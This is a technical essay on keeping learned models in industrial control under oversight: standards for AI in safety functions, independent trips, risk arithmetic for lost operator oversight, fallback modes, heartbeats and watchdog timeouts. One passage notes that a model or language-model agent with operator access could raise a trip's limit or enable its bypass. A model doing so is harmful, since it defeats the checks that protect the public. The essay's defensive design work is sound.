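The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring these classes into the standard. The 2025 draft applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no route for class III algorithms. A note adds that SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. When a supplier advertises a SIL-certified AI computer, the certificate therefore covers the computer but not the model. The draft of the software part covers AI only by referring to outside guidance.

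The third edition of IEC 61508 was nearly finished by December 2026. The final vote on the main parts closed on 13 November, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the first part as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

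TS 22440 is further behind. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the requirements, gives a scope that includes AI within a safety function, a conventional safety function around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the series. The vote and comment period on the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing, *Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three parts seems to have been published by December 2026, so a team that wants to put a class II model inside a safety function today would be working from a technical report and two drafts.

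### A conventional safety function around the model

A conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment mostly avoids these gaps, because the part that needs assurance contains no AI. At the waterworks, this means a chlorine analyser that only the trip uses, a simple relay or safety controller that compares the reading with 4 milligrams per litre, and a contactor that cuts the dosing pump's power. The trip has its own power supply or goes to a known state when it loses power. It doesn't need the monitoring link, the operators or the update channel, so it works equally well when all three are lost.

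The conventional controller between the model and the pump can also clip the model's set points, say to a maximum of 1.5 milligrams per litre. This is worth doing, but it can't replace the trip, because only a device that measures the chlorine itself will react to an overdose caused by a faulty flow meter. If the meter sticks at 600 cubic metres an hour while the real flow is 200, the controller doses for 600, and the water receives 4.5 milligrams per litre from a permitted set point of 1.5.

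TR 5469 warns that simple limits on a model's output, if tight enough to be safe everywhere, can leave the model so little freedom that it merely imitates the limiter and is no longer worth having. In slow processes, the state of a tank or reactor keeps changing after the command changes. A supervisor has to act while a safe state is still within reach, so it needs some model of the process dynamics, worked out with conventional control theory. TR 5469 also describes a simpler backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble.

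Separation has to cover access as well as wiring. A model that can't operate the trip's relay may still be able to raise the trip's limit, switch on its maintenance bypass or access the laptop used to program it. This is easy to prevent for the dosing model and harder for a language-model agent with an operator's login. The trip can send its readings to the model, but the model should not be able to send anything to the trip. In products that combine control and safety functions, the designer has to show that the software keeps them separate.

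Yokogawa seems to have followed this pattern at the Fadhili gas plant. But a trip protects only against hazards that somebody listed and found a limit for. If the model doses 3 milligrams per litre for a month, or slightly too little for a week, the water may be poor and the overdose trip will never activate.

### Could a model perform the safety function itself?

Some engineers would like to use models inside safety functions because certain hazards have no simple sensor. A camera with a neural network can spot a person beside a moving machine, or a wisp of escaping vapour, where a relay has nothing to measure. TR 5469 gives new methods of risk reduction as the reason for considering AI in a safety function. Another argument is that designers routinely give credit to a tired operator who misses one alarm in ten, so it seems inconsistent to give none to a model that misses one in a hundred.

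It is hard to show that a model misses no more than one demand in a hundred. If its true PFD is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the PFD is below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2, a team needs about 300 realistic demands without a miss, and for SIL 3 it needs about 3,000. A real plant may see one demand in a decade, so nearly all of these would have to come from a simulator, and someone would then have to show that the simulator produces the situations that matter. The report gives an example from road traffic, where the designers of a system that must detect every pedestrian have to remember to include people in wheelchairs. Classifiers also often fail silently, giving a confident wrong answer.

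The same arithmetic applies to a conventional trip if testing is the only evidence. But an engineer can also read the trip's logic in full and calculate the hardware's PFD from the failure rates of its parts. For the operator, designers accept a rough PFD of 0.1 and won't normally accept a lower one without a special study. They might reasonably accept 0.1 for a model too, which would be useful but far from enough to replace the trip.

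The case for a model is weak for the chlorine pump, because an analyser and a relay are enough. Where no sensor exists, a sensible use is to let the model stop the equipment in addition to the conventional trips, but claim no risk reduction for it in the safety calculation. If the model can only stop the machine, its misses leave the plant no worse off than before, but it will cause some unnecessary stops, which are themselves hazardous in a process that has to keep running. Another option in TR 5469 is for a person to study what the model has learned and rewrite the useful part as traditional software, which engineers can review in the normal way.

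### A worked example: who catches the overdose?

Layer-of-protection analysis is a common way to do this calculation in the process industries. The analyst takes an event that starts an accident sequence, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each independent layer that could stop the sequence.

At the waterworks, suppose the model overdoses 0.1 times a year, operators miss the alarm with probability 0.1, and the trip fails with probability 0.01, half the allowed maximum of 0.02. Harm then occurs 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year. This calculation gives no credit for the controller's set-point clip, because IEC 61511 allows credit for only one protection layer inside a control system that caused the problem, and the alarm is already that layer. The alarm needs a different sensor and controller from those that failed.

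When the operators are blind, they miss every overdose, and their probability of 0.1 becomes 1. The rate is then 0.001 a year for as long as the blindness lasts. What this does to the long-run average depends on when the overdoses happen:

| Situation | Harmful overdoses per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Operators always watching | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Operators always blind | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
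| Oversight lost 1% of the time, independently of overdoses | 0.000109 | 9,200 years |
| Half of all overdoses happen while oversight is lost | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |

The third row is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001, and the fourth is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.001. Both fit one formula. If q is the share of overdoses that happen while the operators are blind, then

harm per year = 0.1 × 0.01 × [0.1(1 − q) + q] = 0.0001 × (1 + 9q)

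The average outage time does not appear in it and matters only if outages and overdoses are independent. In that case, q equals the share of time without oversight, here 0.01, and the outages add just 9% to the risk, so a designer could reasonably ignore them.

The fourth row can describe the same plant with the same 1% of time without oversight, about 88 hours a year, but with half the overdoses falling within those hours. An overdose is then about 99 times as likely in an hour without oversight as in an hour with it. This is plausible because the hazard and the loss of oversight can share a cause. A lightning strike can burn out the telephone line and corrupt the flow meter, and an intruder who wants to change the dose has every reason to cut off the operators' view first. At Milpitas, a single power failure caused both the hazard and the bad readings. The figure of one half is only an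 illustration. A plant is unlikely to know its own value, because at one overdose a decade it would need centuries of records to measure it.

The owner's limit was 0.0002 a year. The plant meets this comfortably if outages are independent, but exceeds it by a factor of almost three if q is one half. The design passes only if q is at most 1/9, meaning that no more than one overdose in nine happens while nobody can see it.

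It also affects what is worth buying. Suppose the waterworks installs a second telephone line, which covers roadworks and faulty modems and cuts the lost time from 1% to 0.2%. If the storms that upset the dosing still bring down both lines, q stays at one half and the harm stays at 0.00055, even though the availability report would show a fivefold improvement. A radio link with its own battery might lower q more, even if it improved average availability only a little.

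Since nobody knows q, it is more robust to leave the operators out of the calculation. The trip must then meet the limit alone, so 0.1 × PFD ≤ 0.0002 and the PFD can be at most 0.002, which is within SIL 2. The waterworks has to pay for a better trip, but its safety case no longer depends on the operators' view of the plant.

All of this assumes that the trip itself survives the event, and here a small correlation raises the risk even more. If one overdose in a hundred came with a flood that also disabled the trip's cabinet and the alarm, that alone would add 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 harmful overdoses a year, five times the owner's limit, and moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 would not reduce it. The third edition adds requirements on such common-cause failures to the hardware part, and its guidance part has new ways to estimate β, the fraction of failures that hit supposedly independent channels together.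 Those methods concern electronics, so for the flood the designer has to check where the cabinet stands.

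## Choose what the equipment does when oversight is lost

The chlorine trip stops an overdose, but somebody also has to decide in advance what each pump, valve and breaker at the waterworks will do for the rest of a night without oversight. The six main options are to remove the power, hold the last value, go to a fixed value, return to a conventional controller, let the model continue within narrower limits for a set time, or shut down in sequence.

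IEC 62443, the family of security standards for control systems, covers the simplest of these. Under requirement SR 3.6 ("deterministic output") in part 3-3, a control system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. An output is anything a controller sends to equipment, such as a motor speed or a valve position. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, has the matching requirement for single components. It lists three possible states for an output: unpowered, held at its last known good value, or set to a fixed value configured beforehand. At each of the standard's four security levels, a component passes if every output behaves deterministically.

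This requirement is easy to meet. A valve that always opens would pass, even if opening it caused a flood. The requirement also covers only attacks and sets no time limit, so a designer has to extend it to cover severed cables and absent operators, and decide how long each state may last. The maker of the underlying software can't do this for them. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that provides base software for industrial devices, marks the requirement as not applicable to its own product. It tells users to maintain a state machine (a list of a device's conditions and the events that move it between them) that includes the fallback outputs.

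### Remove power, hold the value or fix it

Removing power is attractive because it relies on almost nothing else working. It suits equipment that is hazardous when powered, such as the chlorine dosing pump. It is dangerous when gravity, pressure or a chemical reaction keeps the process going after the power is off. The result also depends on the actuator. A spring can close a valve when power is lost, but a motor-driven valve usually stays where it was.

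The city water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, lost power in a winter storm at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, and an automatic switch failed to connect the second supply. Batteries should have closed the filter valves, but the valves stayed open. Treated water stopped moving onwards, while gravity kept carrying water through the filters into a storage basin under the plant. The basin had no overflow pipe, and the water flooded underground rooms full of pumps and electrical equipment. Power was out for about 80 minutes, but normal production took three days to return and residents had to boil their water until 11 January, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025).

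The department's consultants concluded that the utility caused the crisis by never testing this failsafe. The batteries weren't on the maintenance schedule. The City of Richmond (2025), summarising a separate investigation by the engineering firm HNTB, placed more emphasis on the power supply, citing a winter setting that relied on a single component and the switch that failed. The consultants' account is more useful for choosing a fallback, because every plant loses power eventually.

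Holding the last value avoids a sudden change and is usually the best response to a message that is a few seconds late. It becomes dangerous as process conditions change and the held value no longer suits them. An attacker may also have changed the value before anyone noticed the attack, so a value can be treated as "last known good" only if the controller can tell good values from bad.

A held value can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened on the European grid in January 2019. At 13:25 on 9 January, a telecommunication line between an Austrian and a German substation failed, and TenneT, which runs part of the German grid, stopped receiving measurements of the power flowing to Austria on four lines. Its frequency controller, which adjusts generation to keep supply and demand in balance, kept using the last reading, an export of 723 megawatts. Wind generation in Germany then fell from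 34 gigawatts to 4, and the real flow reversed to an import of up to 330 megawatts. The controller calculated a surplus that didn't exist, at times about 1,000 megawatts, and reduced generation to remove it. The controller was holding an input, whereas SR 3.6 concerns outputs, but a held output can become outdated in the same way.

*Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains why TenneT's checks missed the fault. The equipment sent a measurement only when the value changed, so a dead line looked the same as a steady flow. The system had also copied the single reading and treated the two copies as separate measurements, so they agreed. When TenneT's staff telephoned their neighbours to compare flows, they used correct figures from other instruments, so the calls did not reveal the fault. They found the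 error after 44 hours. By then it had coincided with the evening change of power schedules, and the grid's frequency had dropped to 49.808 hertz, its largest deviation from the normal 50 since 2006. ENTSO-E's follow-up report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, describes such errors as usually small and harmless alone, but a threat when combined with another event.

An engineer can check a fixed value at a desk, long before it is needed. A fixed value is dangerous when no single value suits all conditions, or when the plant has changed since someone chose it. The problem appears as a slow trend in one direction, which is easy to spot if someone is monitoring the plant.

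The designer also has to choose carefully which quantity to fix. Suppose the dosing pump delivers a fixed 350 grams of chlorine an hour, which gives 1 milligram per litre at a flow of 350 cubic metres an hour. At a flow of 200 the concentration rises to 1.75, and at 600 it falls to 0.58. It is better to fix the dose at 1 milligram per litre and adjust the pump's speed using a flow meter, provided the meter works. The designer can't choose each output separately, because if the main pumps lose power while the dosing pump holds its speed, chlorine collects in a pipe of still water.

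### Keep controlling, or stop in order

A conventional controller responds to changes in the process, so it can usually be left running for much longer than an output can be held frozen. It needs a live sensor, a working actuator and settings that still fit the plant. A stuck sensor affects the controller as badly as it affects the model, and nothing visibly changes when control switches from the model to the controller.

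If the model performs well, its owner may trust it enough to let the tank run nearly empty to save electricity, or to run a reactor close to its temperature limit. The conventional controller may not be able to recover from there when it takes over, and a limit alarm or a swinging temperature would show this within minutes. The model therefore has to stay within the range that the conventional controller can handle, even during normal operation.

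Letting the model continue is reasonable when people can still monitor it, or will be able to again soon, and stopping it would do more harm. A simpler device has to limit the model's outputs and how long it continues. A designer can calculate a safe time from the worst outputs that the limits allow, without relying on the model's record. Suppose the tank starts at 1,400 cubic metres and the fallback limits the flow set point to between 250 and 450 cubic metres an hour. At night, when customers draw 200, the worst set point is 450, which overflows the tank after 600 ÷ 250 = 2.4 hours. At peak demand, when they draw 500, the worst is 250, which empties it after 1,400 ÷ 250 = 5.6 hours. A two-hour timer is therefore safe for any flow within the limits. If the tank starts at 1,800, it could overflow in 48 minutes at night, so a level switch should be able to end the model's control before the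 timer does. The chlorine dose needs its own limits.

Shutting down in sequence suits processes that are safe once stopped but dangerous to stop abruptly. If a reaction gives off heat, the control system might stop the feed, keep the coolant and stirrer running until the reactor's contents have cooled, and only then release the pressure. Cutting all power at once would stop the cooling while the reaction continued. But a sequence needs power, sensors and time, and it can stall halfway, so each step needs a time limit and a simple fallback if it doesn't finish. Restarting the plant afterwards also carries risks.

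### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

Suppliers describe fallbacks in terms that are often less exact than they sound. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how engineers use these terms and proposes stricter definitions. The definitions were written for cars, but their logic also applies to a plant. The paper defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For each combination of faults f, o(f) is 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. The paper then compares the available performance, p_a, with the nominal performance, p_nom, which a fault-free system should deliver.

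| Term | Definition | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p_a ≥ p_nom | One of two level sensors fails and the other takes over |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p_a < p_nom | The model's computer fails, and a level switch keeps the tank filled at a higher electricity cost |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | The dosing pump stops after an overdose, and the chlorine already in the tank protects the water for a while |
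| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The only level sensor sticks at 70% while the tank drains |

"Fail-degraded" means roughly what other engineers call "graceful degradation". Some writers call a system "fail-operational" even when it provides only minimal service, which Stolte and colleagues would class as fail-degraded. A buyer should therefore ask what performance remains and after which faults.

The list of faults matters because a system can be fail-safe for one combination of faults but not for another. Twenty distinct faults can form 2^20 combinations, about a million, and if the design fails to cover even one, the system as a whole can't be called fail-safe. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar view, treating a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

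A component and the system around it can also have different labels. In a car that steers with two electric motors, one motor can switch itself off safely while the other keeps steering. Suppose the waterworks has two pumps that each deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, and one shuts itself off. At a peak demand of 500, the tank loses 200 an hour and empties in seven hours. The waterworks is fail-degraded for those seven hours and fail-unsafe after that. The definitions don't include time, so the designer has to add it.

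### How long each fallback lasts at the tank

The tank holds 1,400 of a possible 2,000 cubic metres. If inflow exceeds demand, the tank overflows after 600 ÷ (inflow − demand) hours. If demand exceeds inflow, it runs dry after 1,400 ÷ (demand − inflow) hours.

| Fallback (flow in m³ per hour) | Night, demand 200 | Peak, demand 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove power (0) | Empty in 7 hours | Empty in 2.8 hours |
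| Hold full pumping (600) | Overflows in 1.5 hours | Overflows in 6 hours |
| Hold a night-time flow (200) | Level stays constant | Empty in 4.7 hours |
| Fixed average flow (350) | Overflows in 4 hours | Empty in 9.3 hours |
| Model within 250 to 450, worst case | Overflows in 2.4 hours | Empty in 5.6 hours |
| Local level controller | Runs while sensor and pumps work | Runs while sensor and pumps work |

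Holding the flow at 200 works all night but fails in the morning, so it would pass a one-hour test at midnight. The fixed flow of 350 also fails, even though it equals the daily average if demand is 200 for twelve hours and 500 for the next twelve. The tank gains 1,800 cubic metres at night and loses the same amount during the day. Starting from 1,400, it overflows on the first night or runs dry on the first day.

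The level controller avoids this by switching the pumps on at, say, 1,000 cubic metres and off at 1,600. At night the pumps would run for an hour and a half and then stay off for three. But if a burst main raises demand to 900 cubic metres an hour, the pumps can't keep up even at full flow, and the tank empties in less than five hours.

A fallback therefore needs a duration as well as a value. The instruction "on loss of signal, hold the last value" is incomplete because it sets no time limit. A complete version might be "On loss of signal, hold the last value for 30 seconds, then switch to the level controller. If the level sensor fails, pump at 350 and send someone to the tank within three hours." The three-hour limit is based on the table, which shows that a flow of 350 overflows the tank after four hours at night.

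### Processes with no harmless off state

Some processes are dangerous to stop. On a power grid, generation has to match consumption constantly, so a generator that shuts down during a shortage makes the shortage worse. ENTSO-E's rule of thumb for continental Europe is that a mismatch of 500 megawatts shifts the frequency by about 0.02 hertz. Its members keep 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses. If the 11 gigawatts of wind turbines that lost their service link in 2022 had all stopped, the loss could have been almost four times that reserve. A better fallback for most generators is a local rule that adjusts output according to the frequency they measure themselves.

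Drinking water systems allow more time because their tanks store water. When the stored water runs out, pipes lose pressure, contaminated groundwater can seep in through cracks, and hydrants run dry. Richmond's supply fell below safe levels on the day of the power failure.

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power at first and roughly 0.5% a day later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Cooling therefore has to continue for days, whatever happens to the control room.

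In cases like these, the designer has to decide which function must survive and how little equipment can maintain it. In a reactor, that function is cooling, which designers maintain with pumps on independent power supplies or with natural circulation. The same question is useful for a learned model, because the plant has no fallback for losing the model if the surviving function depends on it.

### Choices for a grid, a waterworks and a plant

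The table applies these options to three functions where an on-site learned model writes set points. The safety instrumented system stays active throughout. The times are illustrative.

| Function | Monitoring link lost | Operators absent | Update channel lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid:** battery that supports frequency | A local rule raises output as frequency falls. It needs only a local measurement, and switching off could deepen a shortage. | The model continues within narrower limits for an hour, then the local rule takes over. Frequency support never depended on an operator's reaction. | The model continues until a date set in advance, then the local rule takes over. People can still see it and stop it. |
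| **Water:** tank filling and chlorine dosing | A level controller runs the pumps, with a fixed chlorine dose paced by flow. Nobody outside could see the model choose a wrong dose. | The model sets flow between 250 and 450 for two hours, with a fixed dose, then the level controller takes over. Alarms can still call someone in. | The model continues until a set date, or until someone changes a pump or the water source. Such changes could take it outside its training data. |
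| **Plant:** feed to a heat-producing reactor | A conventional temperature loop takes over at a reduced feed rate, with a shutdown in sequence after 30 minutes. Less feed means less heat if something goes wrong. | The reactor shuts down in sequence. It is safe once stopped, and its alarms need a person's quick response. | The model finishes the current production run, then the conventional loop takes over. The next run may use a different raw material. |

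The choices for loss of the update channel are the most lenient because operators can still see and control the equipment. But if the supplier phones to report a serious fault in the model, staff should switch the model off at once. When a storm cuts off two kinds of oversight together, the safer of the two choices is the one that relies less on the model.

Other designers could reasonably choose different entries. A battery owner with a well-tested model might let it run longer, and a small waterworks might find it simpler to use the level controller in every column. Changing the reactor's entry for absent operators would need a stronger argument, because the reactor can be stopped and a missed alarm could be serious.

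### Should a model run without supervision?

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies advise owners to give every AI-enabled process a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation. They also advise owners to set thresholds for the switch, such as a minimum level of performance, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", which in many plants rules out simply cutting the power. They would also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

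Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept unsupervised operation for some tasks. They distinguish four oversight modes:

- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts alone within preset safety constraints and fallbacks. Their example is balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts while a person watches and can override it. This suits steady operation.
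- **Human in the loop:** the system needs a person's approval before it acts, as when operators restore service after an outage.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals, limits and escalation rules, especially in a crisis.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that some decisions can't wait for a person, while the agencies would limit AI control partly because a model may itself be too slow for a control loop.

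The European frequency drop of January 2019 supports Sharma and Pursiainen on the need for automatic action. That evening, an automatic scheme in France disconnected 1,250 megawatts of industrial load within five seconds. In Germany, staff at the grid company Amprion disconnected another 124 megawatts by hand, about four minutes after the frequency reached its low point. But the French scheme was traditional automation, which the agencies recommend. The need for speed justifies acting without a person, but using a learned model requires a separate justification. Sharma and Pursiainen give no results from a grid where a model does this job.

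Manual operation worked less well in these cases than the agencies' wording implies. In Ohio in 2003, the operators were working from screens that showed out-of-date data. At Richmond, the valves were in the lowest level of the plant, where water reached a depth of two to three feet in under 12 minutes, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*. The investigators judged that workers could not realistically have closed the valves by hand. Even with staff on duty, manual operation is a fallback only if someone can reach the equipment and finish the job before the harm occurs.

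Conventional automation isn't necessarily safe either. The frequency controller in Germany and the valve controls at San Bruno were both conventional, and both acted on false readings, though in ways an engineer could have predicted.

The disagreement narrows once the monitoring link is lost. Sharma and Pursiainen accept greater autonomy only where people can still monitor and interrupt a system and take back control in time. A model that nobody can monitor doesn't meet that condition, so by their criteria it should hand over, as the agencies advise. They and the agencies still differ over fast tasks that no fixed rule does well. For these tasks, it seems reasonable to let the model continue if a separate device limits its output and the designer has calculated how long the process could tolerate the worst output the device allows. If that time is only seconds, the model has to hand over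 almost as soon as the link fails.

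## Detect the loss in time

A fallback can start only after a device detects the loss, and a failed link can look exactly like a working link with no new data, as TenneT's telecommunication line did in January 2019. SEL, a maker of protective relays, points out that a receiver can't distinguish a cut analogue signal wire from a real reading of zero. If digital messages are sent on a schedule, the receiver can at least treat a missing message as a fault.

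### Heartbeats, counters and quality flags

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals whether or not anything has changed. The receiver runs a watchdog, a timer that restarts with every heartbeat and triggers the fallback if it runs out. If the device sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the watchdog is set to 30 seconds, the fallback starts after three missed heartbeats.

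A heartbeat proves only that something is still transmitting. A program can freeze while the communications software around it keeps resending the last message, so each message needs a sequence number that the program increases by one. If a number repeats, the program has probably frozen, and if numbers are missing, messages have probably been lost. A timestamp records when the sensor took the measurement, which lets the receiver reject a reading that spent ten minutes in a queue, provided the sensor's and receiver's clocks agree.

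On fieldbus, a family of digital networks for field instruments, a value can arrive with a quality flag of Good, Uncertain or Bad. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* lists an option that makes a control block treat Uncertain as Good. Without it, the block treats Uncertain as Bad. This option can therefore determine whether a doubtful chlorine reading keeps the model running or starts the fallback.

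North American grid companies have to set criteria like these for their real-time data. The guidance in NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a reliability standard that its board adopted in 2016, suggests flagging values that are out of range, have not been updated by their source within a set time, or were entered by hand over the live measurement.

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 70%, it will still pass all these checks, because its messages are fresh, correctly numbered and marked Good. To catch the fault, the local controller has to compare the level reading with other measurements, such as the flow into and out of the tank. If the pumps deliver 350 cubic metres an hour and customers draw 500, the level should fall by 2.5% of the tank's capacity in 20 minutes. A reading that stays at 70% would then indicate a possible fault more than eight hours before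 the tank runs dry.

### A live connection with nobody watching

A network test such as a ping shows only that two computers can exchange packets. Human oversight also depends on an alarm program, a screen and a person, and any of them can fail while the network still works, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003.

The NERC standard now requires grid companies to have a monitor, such as a heartbeat or watchdog, that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2023) requires the same of regional coordinators. An early draft called for an "independent" monitor, but the drafters removed the word, so the monitor may be a program inside the same system as long as it does not fail together with the alarm processor. The rule could be stronger, because a monitor on the same server can detect a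 stalled program but not a server failure. A separate device with its own buzzer is the better choice where the owner can afford one.

Even an alarm monitor that works perfectly can't check whether the operator responds to the screen. To test that too, the controller at the tank can send a dummy alarm through the same link, alarm program and display as a real one. The controller restarts its timer only when the operator's acknowledgement gets back to the tank, so a break anywhere in the loop lets the timer run out.

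Operators learn to click such prompts away without looking. Prompts work better if they ask for something operators can only get from the display, such as the current tank level, and the system compares the answer with the real value. If one control room oversees 40 sites and each sends an hourly prompt, the operator has to answer one every 90 seconds, which is distracting. One hourly prompt for the whole room, with the answer passed on to all the sites, would be tolerable. The automatic part of the path can have a much faster heartbeat. A plant then has a timer of perhaps 30 seconds for the link and another of about an hour for the operator, and each can start its own fallback.

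### Mode shedding

Many plants already have equipment that handles the loss of a supervisory computer. In Foundation Fieldbus, a PID loop can run as a "function block" inside the valve or transmitter. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) describes the modes that determine where the block gets its instructions. An operator enters the set point in Automatic, another block supplies it in Cascade, and a host computer writes it in RemoteCascade (RCas). In RemoteOutput (ROut), the host skips the PID calculation and writes the output directly, as a person does in Manual. The waterworks model would use RCas, and a model with direct control would use ROut.

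If the host stops writing, the block drops, or "sheds", to a local mode. Three parameters control this:

- **SHED_RCAS** is the longest time the block will wait for a new set point in RCas.
- **SHED_ROUT** is the corresponding time for outputs in ROut.
- **SHED_OPT** selects the mode to drop to and whether the block returns by itself.

When SHED_RCAS runs out, the status of the incoming set point turns Bad and the block changes mode. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* gives the following options, to which the last column adds their effect on the tank's pumps:

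| SHED_OPT | Mode after the loss | Effect at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shed | Cascade, if permitted | A local level controller supplies the flow set point |
| Shed to Auto | Automatic | The loop holds a fixed flow |
| Shed to Manual | Manual | The pumps keep their speed until a person changes it |
| Shed to retained target | Cascade if the target includes it, otherwise Automatic | Depends on how someone last set the block |

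Each option has two versions. With "normal return", the target mode stays at RCas, and the block follows the model again as soon as valid values arrive. With "no return", the target changes too, and somebody has to select RCas again. If the link keeps dropping out, normal return could repeatedly switch the pumps between model and local control.

Automatic mode may not be safe, because the fixed flow it holds is often the last one the model wrote. The manual for the *UDC 3300*, a stand-alone controller, lists this as an option, along with driving the output to a preset failsafe value. If the model's last set point was 600, the tank still overflows in an hour and a half at night, so cascade with a level controller is the better choice here. Yokogawa and NI describe "normal shed" differently, so an engineer should check which mode the actual device ends up in.

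Systems also differ in what they count as a new value. Yokogawa's block sheds when the host has not renewed the set point. In Emerson's DeltaV control system, according to a contributor to the user forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, the block sheds when the value has not changed, and only if the shed time is above zero. On a calm night, a learned model may correctly write 200 every 10 seconds, and a test for change would make the block shed for no reason. A test for renewal can miss a crashed model if a communications program keeps rewriting the model's last value. A counter that the model itself increases with each calculation avoids both problems, if the local controller checks it.

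Mode shedding detects only a loss of communication between the model and the loop. If the model runs on a computer beside the tank, it keeps sending fresh set points after the control room loses contact, so the block never sheds. The loop would also keep running without the model. *Fieldbus enables operators to attain control in the field* (Verhappen, 2011) presents this as an advantage for offshore platforms, because field devices that lose the control system keep controlling at the last set point, though operators can no longer see them. In a plant with a learned model, the local controller therefore needs a second timer that restarts with each heartbeat from the control room. When the timer runs out, it forces the block out of RCas even if the model is still writing set points.

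### How long safety protocols and substations wait

Safety protocols use short timeouts and a fixed reaction. In PROFIsafe, which carries safety messages over ordinary factory networks, a device goes to its safe state if the next valid message doesn't arrive within the watchdog time, according to the manual for the *BNI IOF-329-P02-Z038*, a safety input/output module. SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* advises a watchdog time of at least three cycles of the safety program, typically 150 milliseconds or more. The upper limit depends on the hazard, and PLCnext's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)* says to derive it from the slowest response the application can tolerate. The PROFIsafe profile recommends a tighter limit, no more than 30% above the sum of the expected delays, as quoted in a user forum post by PS-cE (2024), *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than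 130%*. If those delays come to 120 milliseconds, the limit is 156 milliseconds.

OPC UA Safety, a newer protocol, works by request and reply, as OPC Foundation's *Behaviour* describes. The receiver, or consumer, starts its watchdog and sends a request with a number that increases each time. The provider returns that number with the data, identity codes and a checksum (CRC). If a valid reply doesn't arrive in time, the consumer replaces the safety data with fail-safe values, which are zero unless the application substitutes something else. The consumer tolerates one corrupted message, but after two in close succession it switches to fail-safe values and waits for an operator's acknowledgement.

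A new safety command can take almost twice the watchdog timeout to arrive without the watchdog running out. This happens when the command just misses one exchange and travels with the next, and both exchanges take slightly less than the timeout. A designer can easily mistake the timeout for the longest possible delay.

Relays in substations instead exchange GOOSE messages, a format defined in the standard IEC 61850. After a change, such as a breaker opening, the sender repeats the message within a few milliseconds and then lengthens the interval to a few seconds, according to *Cyber Security Threats to IEC 61850 Based Transmission Line Protection Schemes* (2021). The slow repeats serve as heartbeats. Each message also carries a "time allowed to live", and if no new message arrives within it, the receiver assumes the association is lost, according to ABB's *SAM600 IO*. In an example from ABB's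 *AC500 IEC61850 resend GOOSE messages*, the time allowed to live is 4,000 milliseconds and the sender repeats the message every 2,000. One counter goes up with each repeat, and another stays the same until the value changes.

In a substation, a fault message arrives within milliseconds, but the receiver may need four seconds to detect that the sender has failed. SEL's relay-to-relay protocol removes most of that delay by sending a message every 2 milliseconds over a dedicated link. The engineer also has to choose how the system responds to lost messages. A machine can usually stop when its safety messages stop, but a relay that disconnected a healthy line after every late message would weaken the grid it protects.

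### The time budget

How long a watchdog may wait depends on how soon harm would follow. The process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the harmful event, if the safety function does nothing. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives this definition from IEC 61508 and adds that the response has to be quick enough under worst-case conditions. The condition to meet is

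detection + switching + actuator movement + process response ≤ allowed share of the process safety time

Suppose a few customers take water from the main before it reaches the tank, and overdosed water gets to the first of them 1,200 seconds after leaving the dosing point. The protective action is to close a valve in the main just upstream of that customer. The waterworks allows itself half the process safety time, or 600 seconds.

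| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Analyser lag | 180 |
| Three missed heartbeats, 10 seconds apart | 30 |
| Logic | 5 |
| Valve closure | 120 |
| **Total** | **335** |

The sum includes the heartbeats because the link from the analyser could fail just before the high reading gets through. The valve would then close because the heartbeats had stopped, 30 seconds later than if the reading had arrived. The process response adds no time here, since a closed valve stops the water at once. It would add time in a reactor, because the contents stay hot after the feed stops.

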